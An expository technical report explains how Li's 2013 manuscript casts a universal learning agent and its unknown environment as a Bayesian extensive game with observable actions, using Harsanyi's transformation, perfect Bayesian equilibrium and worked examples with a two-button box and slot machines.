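# An agent and an unknown environment as a Bayesian extensive game with observable actions

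## The agent, the environment and the type of game that joins them

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. In a Bayesian extensive game with observable actions, play unfolds over time, every player sees every move, and each player has a type, a private fact about itself that the others can only form beliefs about. Economists use such games to study hiring, for example, where a worker knows her own ability and the employer has to guess it from her schooling.

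The same class of game can describe a single agent in an environment it does not yet understand, such as a program learning to navigate an unfamiliar maze. The environment is treated as a second player, nature, whose moves are the responses the agent receives to its actions. Nature's type is the law that governs those responses. The agent starts with beliefs about that law, revises them as responses arrive, and uses them to choose its actions. Li (2013), in *Leibniz, Digital Philosophy and UAI*, built this correspondence by combining a textbook class of games with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theory of universal agents (UAI stands for universal artificial intelligence).

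### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment returns a percept $x_k$ from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$. A percept is everything the agent receives in that cycle, often an observation and a numerical reward. Li pictures the two as computing machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes $a_k$ on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes $x_k$ on the other. The agent reads $x_k$ before the next cycle begins, and neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it.

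A history $h$ is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1x_1a_2x_2\ldots$ The agent moves after a percept, and nature moves after an action. Both players see the whole history, which is the agent's only source of information.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid h)$ of each action $a$ after each history $h$. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action after each history. A policy can depend on the whole history, so learning doesn't have to be modeled separately. For example, an agent that tries two levers for a while and then settles on the better one follows a single fixed policy from the start.

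An environment measure $\nu$ does the same for percepts. It gives the probability $\nu(x\mid ha)$ of each next percept $x$ after history $h$ and action $a$, and for every $h$ and $a$ these probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying them along a history gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

$$\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\nu(x_1\mid a_1)\,\nu(x_2\mid a_1x_1a_2)\cdots\nu(x_n\mid a_1x_1\ldots a_{n-1}x_{n-1}a_n)$$

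Here $x_{1:n}$ abbreviates $x_1\ldots x_n$, and $x_{<n}$ will stand for the same string without its last member. The bar is slightly treacherous. It looks like ordinary conditional probability, but $\nu$ assigns no probabilities to actions. For every string of actions it supplies a separate distribution over strings of percepts, and the probabilities of the actions come from the policy. It takes both to settle how likely a history is:

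$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(a_1x_1\ldots a_nx_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\,\nu(x_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the history after $k-1$ full cycles.

A family of distributions with one member for every string of actions could in principle allow something absurd, an action on Tuesday that alters what the agent saw on Monday. Li excludes this with the chronological condition:

$$\nu(x_{<n}\mid a_{<n})=\sum_{x_n\in\mathcal{X}}\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})\qquad\text{for all }a_{1:n}\text{ and }x_{<n}$$

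The right-hand side sums the probability of all $n$ percepts given all $n$ actions over the possible last percepts. This sum must equal the left-hand side, which does not contain $a_n$, so the agent's last action does not affect the probabilities of the earlier percepts.

A box has two buttons, L and R, and a lamp that is on (1) or off (0) after each press. The agent presses L first. If it then presses L again, the pairs of lamp states 11, 10, 01 and 00 have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the lamp is on after the first press with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If it presses R instead, the pairs can have different probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, as long as the first two still add up to 0.7. If the first two were 0.5 and 0.4, pressing R second would raise the probability that the lamp had already come on to 0.9, and the box would not count as an environment.

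The condition of observable actions still allows percepts to depend on the entire past and the environment to have inner workings that the agent never observes. For example, a shuffled deck of cards has a definite order that no one at the table can see, but each possible next card has a probability given the cards already shown, and $\nu$ contains only these probabilities.

To give the agent a goal, Li also assigns a bounded utility to each history and discount weights to future cycles. The weights have a finite sum, so the expected total utility is finite even if the interaction never ends. Reward is the special case in which the utility of a cycle is the number received with the percept.

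### Turning ignorance of the rules into a move by chance

An agent in an unknown environment has seen every move so far but does not know how the game works. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished imperfect information from incomplete information. Players have imperfect information when they have missed some earlier moves, and incomplete information when they do not know the rules, such as one another's payoffs or available strategies. Game theorists of the time had studied imperfect information at length but had made little progress on incomplete information.

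Harsanyi argued that games with incomplete information were hard to analyze because they lead to an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be. It also depends on what it thinks the second firm expects about the first firm's costs, then on what it thinks the second firm thinks about that expectation, and so on. A full description would need an endless series of probability distributions over other probability distributions.

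His remedy was to replace the game with one that begins with a lottery. Before either firm acts, chance draws each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm knows about its rival. Both firms know the joint probabilities of these draws, but each sees only the results that concern itself. Both now know the rules, which include the lottery and its odds, and lack only some information about an earlier move. This is imperfect information, which game theory already had tools to handle. A player's type is the result of the draw for that player, and a single distribution over types replaces the infinite tower of beliefs.

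According to Harsanyi, players can be ignorant of what physically happens when they act, what the players want, or which strategies they have. He showed that all three kinds of ignorance reduce to ignorance about payoffs. For instance, a strategy that a player lacks can be treated as one that the player has but that would give a very low payoff. An agent in an unknown environment has the first kind of ignorance, because it does not know which percept will follow its action.

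The equivalence of the two games rests on the postulate that Bayesian players use their subjective probabilities exactly as they would use known objective probabilities of the same size, so nobody has to believe that the lottery took place. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, makes the related point that "genuine" incomplete information differs in interpretation from asymmetric information about a real chance move, although the same mathematical structure can represent either. The draw is a real event when an engineer picks a maze at random and puts a robot in it, but when a physicist wonders which laws hold, it only represents her uncertainty.

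Two difficulties that occupied Harsanyi largely disappear when the other player is an environment. The first is the regress of beliefs about beliefs, which stops at its first step because the environment's responses depend on what the agent does and never on what the environment expects the agent to do. The second is consistency. The subjective distributions of several players may not all be derivable from a single lottery, and then no equivalent game of this form exists. Here only the agent's beliefs about nature matter, so the agent's prior can be the lottery.

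### The parts of the game

Osborne and Rubinstein, in *A course in game theory*, a textbook of 1994, defined the class of games that Li borrows. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* reproduce the definition, and it is still classroom material: Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 11*, gives nearly the same one. A game of this class consists of:

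- a set of players $N$, a set of histories $H$, and a player function $P$ that determines who moves after each unfinished history (several players may move at once);
- for each player $i$, a finite set of types $\Theta_i$;
- for each player $i$, a prior probability measure $p_i$ on $\Theta_i$, with $p_i(\theta_i)>0$ for every type, the priors of different players being independent;
- for each player $i$, a utility function $u_i(\theta,z)$, where $\theta$ lists the types of all the players and $z$ is the finished history.

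Observability is a strong assumption. In *Sequential Games* (2026), a textbook from Bocconi University, it means that a history becomes common knowledge as soon as it occurs: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without this assumption, the theorist would also have to describe what each player believes the others have seen. Osborne and Rubinstein also assume independent priors, which rules out a possibility that Harsanyi's lottery allowed, that one player's type carries information about another's.

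Filling in the parts for an agent and its environment is mostly mechanical.

| Part of the game | In the agent's case |
|---|---|
| Players | the agent and nature |
| Histories | sequences $a_1x_1a_2x_2\ldots$ |
| Who moves | the agent after a percept, nature after an action |
| Nature's types | the candidate environment measures $\nu$ |
| Prior on nature's type | the weight $w(\nu)$ that the agent gives to $\nu$ at the start |
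| Agent's utility | the discounted sum of utilities along the history |

The utility function in the general definition takes types as well as histories, so an agent's utility could depend directly on which environment it is in, even when two environments would send it identical percepts. In Li's game, however, the agent's utility depends only on the history.

The word "nature" has two meanings in this literature. In the economics textbooks, nature is the lottery that draws the types at time 0 and makes no further moves. In Li's work, nature is the environment, which emits a percept in every cycle. Calling the opening draw "chance" and the continuing player "nature" avoids confusion.

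A player must have payoffs, and an environment has no obvious ones. Li gives nature a payoff of 1 if its type could have produced the history and 0 otherwise. Nature therefore always earns the maximum by emitting percepts in accordance with its type, whatever the agent does, and it gains nothing by helping or harming the agent. Formally, Li gives the agent types as well. In the simplest version of the game, there is one for each policy the agent might follow. These types don't affect how nature acts, so for most purposes the agent might as well have a single type.

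Li's games do not exactly fit the textbook definition, because Osborne and Rubinstein require finitely many types and Li works with infinite sets of environments. At one point Li takes nature's types to be all environment measures, but that set is uncountable, and no prior can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable set. Li's later definition of the mixture environment $\xi$ (the average of all the candidates, each weighted by its prior) avoids this problem by assuming a countable class, where weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can all be positive and still add up to 1. The definition of equilibrium then still works, with infinite sums in place of finite ones, but theorems about finite games may not carry over. For example, Osborne and Rubinstein proved that in finite games of this class every sequential equilibrium, a more demanding concept than perfect Bayesian equilibrium,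 yields a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The same result for Li's games would need its own proof.

### What makes a pair of strategies and beliefs an equilibrium

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This condition is too weak for games that unfold over time because, as Battigalli (2026) explains in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, the strategies can include poor responses after histories that should not occur if everyone follows the equilibrium. For example, if an agent's policy is never to open a certain door, the agent loses nothing, as judged from the first cycle, when the policy also prescribes a bad action for the room behind it. The "perfect" in perfect Bayesian equilibrium means that players must respond well after these histories too.

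The equilibrium consists of a strategy $\sigma_i$ for each player $i$ and a belief system. The strategy specifies how each of the player's types behaves. The belief system assigns to each player $i$ and each history $h$ a probability distribution $w_i(\cdot\mid h)$ over player $i$'s types.

The distribution $w_i$ is the common belief of all the players other than $i$ about player $i$'s type, as defined in the *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* notes. It is not player $i$'s own belief, since player $i$ already knows its type. In a game between an agent and nature, the distribution with nature's index is therefore the agent's belief about nature. Li writes this belief as $\mu_e(h)$, where $e$ stands for the environment that the belief is about. Li also uses $\mu$ without a subscript both for an environment and for the prior over deterministic environments. In what follows, $w(\nu\mid h)$, with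 no subscript, is the agent's degree of belief after history $h$ that the true environment is $\nu$.

Strategies and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if they meet four conditions.

*Sequential rationality* requires that, after every unfinished history, no player due to move, whatever its type, can do better by switching from its equilibrium strategy, given the other players' strategies and its current beliefs about their types. For the agent, this means that $\pi$ maximises expected utility under $w(\cdot\mid h)$ from every history onward, including histories that $\pi$ would never lead to. Nature meets the condition by acting according to its type, since that gives it the highest possible payoff.

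*Correct initial beliefs.* Before anyone has moved, the belief about player $i$ equals the prior, $w_i(\theta_i\mid\varnothing)=p_i(\theta_i)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty history. "Correct" means that the belief matches the probabilities in the opening lottery. If that lottery only represents the agent's uncertainty, the condition requires just that the agent start from its own prior, even if that prior fits the world badly.

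*Action-determined beliefs.* Only player $i$'s own moves can change what the others believe about player $i$. If $i$ does not move after $h$, the belief about $i$ stays as it was. If $i$ moves at the same time as others, the others' moves make no difference to it. The *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* notes give the reason in a sentence: "You can't signal what you don't know." The types are independent, so an action chosen in ignorance of $i$'s type carries no news about it. For the agent this gives

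$$w(\nu\mid ha)=w(\nu\mid h)$$

The agent learns about the box only from the lamp, not from its own choice of button. This assumption excludes agents whose own choice is a clue to the kind of world they are in.

*Bayesian updating.* When player $i$ makes a move $b$ that had positive probability under the current belief, the others revise by Bayes' rule:

$$w_i(\theta_i'\mid h,b)=\frac{\sigma_i(\theta_i')(h)(b)\;w_i(\theta_i'\mid h)}{\sum_{\theta_i\in\Theta_i}\sigma_i(\theta_i)(h)(b)\;w_i(\theta_i\mid h)}$$

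Here $\sigma_i(\theta_i)(h)(b)$ is the probability that type $\theta_i$ makes move $b$ after $h$. The formula shifts weight toward the types that were more likely to make the observed move. When the types are environments and the move is a percept, it is the ordinary Bayesian rule for updating hypotheses on data.

If every type that the other players still consider possible would make the move with probability zero, the denominator is zero and the rule is undefined. The other players may then adopt any new belief, which they update until a move contradicts it again. *Sequential Games* uses the same convention and calls the beliefs adopted after a complete surprise "brand new".

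In games between people, this freedom can support many equilibria, as the hiring game mentioned at the start shows. Let the worker's productivity be 1 or 2 with equal probability. She chooses an amount of education $e$ that costs her $e$ divided by her productivity, and the employer pays a wage equal to her expected productivity. Education does not affect her productivity. Suppose both types choose the same amount $e^*$. The employer learns nothing from it and pays 1.5. Neither type chooses any other amount, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the employer believes after seeing one. The employer may believe that such a worker is of the less productive type and pay her 1. A worker of that type then has no reason to deviate as long as $1.5-e^*\geq 1$. The more productive type has even less reason, since education costs her half as much. Every $e^*$ from 0 to 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium,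 and each positive one depends on a belief that is never tested in equilibrium. In other equilibria, the less productive worker gets no education and the more productive one gets some amount between 1 and 2.

An environment is much less able to leave the agent without a posterior, because each of its types has fixed behaviour and cannot adjust it to the agent's beliefs. If every candidate has positive prior weight, Bayes' rule fails to give a posterior only when no candidate in the class allows the history that has occurred. With probability 1, an agent whose class includes the true environment never meets such a history. Even then, Bayes' rule does not tell the agent what it would have perceived after actions it never takes.

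Game theorists use the term "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for several related concepts. Battigalli's slides adopt the most general one that meets a minimal requirement of consistency with Bayes' rule. Many applied papers require only that players use Bayes' rule "whenever possible", and *A Formal Definition of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Extensive Games* gives examples where it is unclear what that phrase means. Osborne and Rubinstein avoid this vagueness by limiting their definition to games with observable actions. In those games, beliefs concern only the types that chance drew at the start, and the definition specifies exactly when the updating condition applies.

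### Where the formulation comes from

Li's unpublished manuscript is dated 23 September 2013 and gives an address at Peking University's Center for Logic, Language and Cognition. Li sums up its programme in a caption: "Intelligence is an equilibrium, we just have to identify the game." The manuscript starts with Leibniz's metaphysics, then discusses the idea that the universe is a computation. From page 15 of 40 on, it turns to games and presents Hutter's agents as equilibria of two of them. Nature's types are deterministic programs in one game and environment measures in the other.

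In a Chinese philosophy journal, Li repeats that intelligence is a kind of equilibrium and leaves the formal work to other papers (李, 2020, *莱布尼茨哲学的一种现代阐释及其对通用人工智能的启示*; English title "A Re-interpretation of Leibniz and Its Inspirations to Universal Artificial Intelligence"). Li restates the 2013 result in one sentence, by describing AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent for an unknown computable environment, as the equilibrium of a dynamic game of incomplete information with observable actions, after a Harsanyi transformation with a prior that favours simple environments.

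The sentence has "Bayes–Nash equilibrium" where the manuscript had "perfect Bayesian equilibrium". On the definitions above, that is a weaker claim, because a Bayes–Nash equilibrium does not constrain what the agent does after histories that its policy avoids. The difference matters little in practice. If nature acts according to its type and the agent's way of discounting the future does not change over time, a policy that is optimal at the start is also optimal after every history it reaches with positive probability. The two concepts can then differ only in what the agent would do after actions it never takes or percepts it considered impossible.

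Few authors have used this exact form, probably because when nature is indifferent it yields the same policy as maximising expected utility under a prior, which needs no second player. But writing the problem as a game makes each assumption explicit, including nature's payoffs and the independence of the agent's choices from nature's type, so a theorist can change them one at a time.

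## The game with deterministic environments

An environment can be unknown without being random. A combination lock always responds the same way to the same sequence of turns, and someone who has forgotten the code is uncertain only about which of many possible locks it is. Li's first game, $\Gamma_1$, covers deterministic environments like this one. Nature's types are deterministic programs, each of which turns a string of actions into a string of percepts, and the agent's types are deterministic policies. A policy and a program together produce exactly one history. Li writes $p$ for a policy and $q$ for a program, but this report keeps $\pi$ and $\nu$, since a program is an environment measure $\nu$ for which $\nu(x\mid ha)$ equals 1 for one percept and 0 for all the others.

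If the lamp on the earlier two-button box always responds to the same button in the same way, there are four candidate environments: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit is the response to L and the second is the response to R, so in 01 the lamp comes on for R but never for L. The agent's prior weights for the four are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It presses twice and gets a payoff of 1 each time the lamp comes on.

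The agent has eight policies. Each policy specifies which button to press first, which to press second if the lamp came on, and which to press second if it stayed off. The table gives each policy's total in each environment and its average under the prior.

| First press | If on, then | If off, then | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | L | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
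| L | L | R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| R | R | R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| R | L | L | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| L | R | R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| L | L | L | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| R | L | R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| L | R | L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

### Twenty Nash equilibria in one small box

Li first tries the problem without any beliefs. The agent picks a policy, nature picks a program, and in a Nash equilibrium each is a best reply to the other. Nature's payoff is 1 for any program that fits the history, and before the first press every program fits. Nature therefore never has a reason to switch, and the only real condition falls on the agent. Writing $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ for the discounted utility that $\pi$ collects after history $h$ if $\nu$ is the true environment, the Nash equilibria are all the pairs

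$$\{(\pi,\nu):\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)\ge V^{\pi'}_{\nu}(h)\ \text{for every policy }\pi'\text{ consistent with }h\}$$

In the box, 20 of the 32 possible pairs are Nash equilibria. All eight policies are best replies to 00, where neither button works, and to 11, where both do. Two policies are best replies to 01, and two to 10. Even the policy in the last row, which abandons a button that worked and repeats one that failed, belongs to two equilibria. Recommending "a Nash equilibrium policy" would therefore rule out none of the eight policies.

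Li points out that no policy does best against every program, so the agent can't choose its policy on that basis. In the box, the best reply to 01 starts with R and the best reply to 10 starts with L. This depends on which programs the agent considers possible. Without 10, the policy in the first row would be best against all the rest. For large classes of environments, even a weaker requirement can be impossible to meet. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows that, for every reasonable way of discounting the future, no agent plays optimally in the limit in all deterministic computable environments, however many mistakes it is allowed to make first.

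It is also odd to speak of a best reply to a program that the agent cannot identify. Li therefore uses Harsanyi's lottery, in which chance draws the program. Nature was indifferent among the programs when it could pick any of them, but now it does best to run the one drawn, so only the agent has a decision left to make.

### Belief by elimination

The agent's belief follows from the equilibrium conditions. Its own press doesn't change this belief. When a percept arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability that the program assigned to that percept. For a deterministic program, this probability is either 0 or 1, so the weight of any program that predicted a different percept becomes 0 and stays there. The agent then divides the remaining weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

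Let $\mathcal{M}_h$ be the set of candidates that would have produced all the percepts in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. Each update divides all the remaining weights by the same number, so the intermediate divisions collapse into one:

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{w(\nu)}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal{M}_h}w(\nu')}&\text{if }\nu\in\mathcal{M}_h\\[2ex]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here is what the first press does to the four weights.

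| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any press | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| R, lamp on | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| R, lamp off | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| L, lamp on | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| L, lamp off | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing from pressing the same button again, but pressing the other button leaves a single candidate with weight 1. For example, if pressing R and then L leaves the lamp off both times, the environment is 00.

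The ratios between the probabilities of the remaining candidates never change. Environment 00 was twice as likely as 10 at the start, and it is still twice as likely after R has failed. Evidence can only rule out deterministic programs, so any preference among the programs that still fit comes from the prior, however long the agent has been watching.

If R turns the lamp on at the first press but not at the second, all four programs are wrong and Bayes' rule gives no posterior. Li's formula then assigns zero to everything, which is not a probability distribution.

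Researchers in automated planning also arrived at this rule. Bonet (2009), in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, studied problems with a hidden state in which both state changes and observations are deterministic. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of acting on a state one cannot fully see.) The only uncertainty is about the initial state. After each observation, the agent rules out the states that don't match and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Examples include the code-guessing game Mastermind, finding a counterfeit coin with a balance scale, and diagnosing a fault from tests that always give the same result for the same fault.

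Bonet shows that the number of states the agent considers possible never grows, and that only finitely many beliefs can arise from a given starting belief. In a general POMDP, infinitely many can typically arise. For the box, nine can arise, because there are two buttons and the agent either has not tried a given button, knows that it works or knows that it fails.

Deterministic environments can also represent random ones if the random outcomes are fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. For example, a sealed list of results written today can replace tomorrow's die rolls. *Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (2023) uses this method to turn any finite POMDP with independent noise into a deterministic one, by adding every future random event to the unknown starting state. This drastically increases the number of starting states.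 *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) likewise describes noisy environments as mixtures of deterministic ones, and Li proves that the agent in $\Gamma_1$ acts exactly like one facing the corresponding random environment.

### The best plan under that belief

If the agent knew the program, it could work out every percept in advance, so its best plan would be a fixed list of actions, such as R, R in environment 01. Hutter (2003) starts from this case in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and remarks that assuming a completely known deterministic environment "has trivialized everything".

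An agent that does not know the program has to average. Li calls $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ the *ex post* value of a policy, its value once the environment is known. The *ex interim* value weights these values by the agent's current belief:

$$V^{\pi}_{w}(h)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_h}w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_h}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)}{\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_h}w(\nu)}$$

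After history $h$, the agent finds a policy with the highest *ex interim* value among those that would have taken the actions in $h$. It performs that policy's next action, waits for the percept, deletes the programs that the percept contradicts and repeats the calculation. The denominator in the *ex interim* value is the same for every policy, so the agent could skip dividing by it and still choose the same actions.

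This agent is AIμ in its functional form, where μ is Hutter's symbol for the prior over programs. The form is called functional because it compares whole policies and whole programs, each treated as a function from strings to strings, instead of reasoning backward from the last cycle to the first. Hutter defined AIμ without a second player, for an agent that adds up rewards over a finite lifetime. Li's version allows other utilities and discount weights.

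It is more a definition than a practical method. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, there are finitely many policies, so a computer could in principle check them all. But the number of policies grows quickly, from eight for two presses to $2^{31}$, over two billion, for five.

The agent recalculates its plan after every percept. Hutter notes that if the agent's lifetime is fixed, the actions it chooses one at a time match the policy that looked best at the start. If the horizon moves as the agent goes along, the actions may depart from that policy.

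Li's use of policies as the agent's types fits awkwardly with this. The agent's payoff depends only on the history, so an agent whose type was a bad policy would gain by abandoning it, and sequential rationality requires it to do so. Li's equilibrium strategy specifies actions only for the types that are optimal policies. For the other types it assigns every action probability 0, so it is not a strategy. Giving the agent a single type avoids the problem.

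### Two presses, worked through

Suppose the agent tries R first. With probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 the lamp comes on. The agent then knows that R works and presses it again, for a total of 2. With probability 0.6 the lamp stays off, and pressing R again would be pointless. The remaining candidates are 00 and 10, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, so L works with probability 1/3. The plan is worth

$$0.4\times 2+0.6\times\tfrac13=1.0$$

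If the agent tries L first, the lamp comes on with probability 0.3. If it stays off, R works with probability 3/7, and the plan is worth

$$0.3\times 2+0.7\times\tfrac37=0.9$$

So the agent starts with R, presses it again if the lamp comes on, and otherwise switches to L. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires that, if the agent pressed L first by mistake, it would press L again if the lamp came on and R if it did not. The second press has a single best choice in all four cases. Only one policy is left, whereas Nash equilibrium allowed all eight.

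That policy is best on average but not in every environment. In environment 10 it earns 1, while the policy that starts with L earns 2. An agent that learned the environment before its first press would earn 2 whenever either button works, which has probability 0.6, so it would average 1.2. The agent that doesn't know the environment averages 0.2 less, and the whole difference comes from environment 10, where it wastes its first press.

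The two plans differ by the weight of 01 minus the weight of 10, which is 0.1. The weights of 00 and 11 don't affect the choice, since the order of the buttons makes no difference in either. If the agent had started with 0.2 on 01 and 0.3 on 10, it would have begun with L in equilibrium, even though the physical box was the same.

In this example, the button with the better chance on the first press is also the better start for the whole game, so an agent that looked only one press ahead would do equally well. Hutter gives chess as a case where looking only one move ahead fails. The reward comes only at the end of a won game, so a player who maximised the reward of the next move would play very badly.

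An agent can eliminate environments without averaging over those that remain. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, designed an agent that removes contradicted environments in the same way but ignores the weights of the rest. It picks the remaining environment where it could get the most reward, acts as though that environment were the true one, and picks again when a percept contradicts it. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so a finite class allows only finitely many contradictions. From some point on the agent acts optimally, whichever environment in the class is the true one. With four environments, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per cycle, their bound implies that the agent's discounted future reward falls short of the optimum by more than 1, out of a maximum of 10, in at most 92 cycles.

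A Bayesian agent has no such guarantee, even if every candidate starts with positive weight, but the optimist cannot use the information in the prior. In the box, three environments offer the maximum, and Sunehag and Hutter break ties by taking the first in a list. If 10 is first, their agent starts with L and earns 0.9 on average.

How much the agent can learn by elimination also depends on the prior. In all four candidates, a button that works once keeps working. Without this restriction, the lamp's first state can depend on the first press in four ways, and its second state can depend on the pair of presses in sixteen ways, which makes 64 deterministic programs. If the agent gives all 64 the same weight, the first percept still eliminates half of them, but exactly half of the remaining 32 turn the lamp on at the next press, whichever button the agent chooses. All eight policies are then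 worth 1.0, so the agent gains nothing from what it has seen. To learn anything useful, it needs a prior that favours some programs over others. Li provides such a prior for the universal agent by giving shorter programs more weight.

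## The game with random environments: updating after each action and percept

If a candidate environment is a slot machine that pays out on 80 percent of pulls, a loss doesn't rule it out the way a wrong percept ruled out a deterministic program. The loss changes its probability by an amount that depends on how often the other candidates produce losses.

Li's second game, $\Gamma_2$, covers environments of this kind. Nature's types are now environment measures with any probabilities from 0 to 1, and a type's strategy is the measure itself. After history $h$ and action $a$, nature of type $\nu$ emits percept $x$ with probability

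$$\sigma_e(\nu)(ha)(x)=\nu(x\mid ha)$$

As in $\Gamma_1$, chance draws $\nu$ from the prior $w$. Under the payoff Li gives nature, following the measure is a best reply, though not the only one.

Suppose there are two kinds of slot machine that look alike. Each has a lever L and a lever R, and each pull pays 1 or 0, independently of earlier pulls. The agent faces one machine and gives each kind a probability of one half.

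| Probability of a win | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Machine B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### The two steps of the update

A cycle adds an action and then a percept to the history, so the belief has two chances to change. At the first it stays where it is:

$$w(\nu\mid ha)=w(\nu\mid h)$$

This is the condition of action-determined beliefs. The agent may pull L because it thinks A is likely, but pulling L gives it no further evidence for A.

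Then the percept arrives, and the agent applies Bayes' rule as in $\Gamma_1$, except that a candidate can now give the percept any probability from 0 to 1:

$$w(\nu\mid hax)=\frac{\nu(x\mid ha)\,w(\nu\mid h)}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal{M}}\nu'(x\mid ha)\,w(\nu'\mid h)}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of candidates. If the agent pulls L and wins, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing by their total of 0.55 gives a belief in A of 0.727. If the agent then pulls R and loses, its belief in A rises again, to 0.8, because A is the machine with the worse R lever. The same loss on the very first pull would have raised the belief only from 0.5 to 0.6.

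The arithmetic is easier with odds. The denominator is the same for both machines, so it cancels in their ratio, and each result multiplies the odds of A against B by a fixed factor: 8/3 for a win on L, 2/7 for a loss on L, 2/3 for a win on R and 3/2 for a loss on R. A win on L and a loss on R, in either order, give odds of 8/3 × 3/2 = 4, which is a belief of 0.8 in A. In $\Gamma_1$ the ratio between two surviving candidates stayed at its prior value, but here almost every percept changes it.

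Before the agent acts, the expected value of its updated belief equals its current belief. A first pull of L moves the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.727 with probability 0.55, or to 0.222 with probability 0.45, and the probability-weighted average of these is 0.5.

Repeating the two steps for $n$ cycles gives a single formula:

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu')\,\nu'(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})}$$

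Li obtains the formula by induction. Before the first cycle, it equals the prior. If it holds after $n$ cycles, updating on the next percept $x$ multiplies the numerator by $\nu(x\mid ha)$, which turns the probability of $n$ percepts into the probability of $n+1$. The old denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the agent rescales. If every $\nu$ is deterministic, every percept string has probability 0 or 1, and the formula becomes the elimination rule of $\Gamma_1$.

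The agent's policy does not appear in the formula. The full probability of a history includes a factor $\pi(a\mid h)$ for each action, but the agent chooses without seeing $\nu$, so these factors are the same for every candidate and cancel too. A win on L is therefore equally good evidence whether the agent pulled the lever deliberately or by accident.

### One environment in place of many

The denominator of the combined formula is the probability of the percepts averaged over all the candidates, which is the mixture environment:

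$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) shows that the mixture $\xi$ is itself an environment measure. Summing $\xi$ over the last percept gives the same result as summing each $\nu$ over that percept and then averaging. Each $\nu$ satisfies the chronological condition, so its sum does not depend on the last action, and neither does the average.

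To predict the next percept, the agent can average the candidates' predictions using its current beliefs. Substituting the combined formula gives

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(x\mid ha)=\frac{\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}x\mid a_{1:n}a)}{\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})}=\frac{\xi(x_{1:n}x\mid a_{1:n}a)}{\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})}=\xi(x\mid ha)$$

So an agent that updates its beliefs before predicting makes the same predictions as one that only conditions $\xi$ on the history.

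On the slot machine, the probability under $\xi$ that L pays on the first pull is 0.55. After a win on L, the updated belief gives a second win on L probability 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. Conditioning $\xi$ on the first win gives the same number, because two wins in a row on L have probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.365, and 0.365 / 0.55 = 0.664.

A and B have no memory, but $\xi$ does, since its L lever is more likely to pay after it has paid. So $\xi$ is a third machine. The prior weights apply to the probabilities of whole strings of percepts. An easy mistake is to average the one-step predictions with these weights, which gives 0.55 for L on every pull, however many times L has paid.

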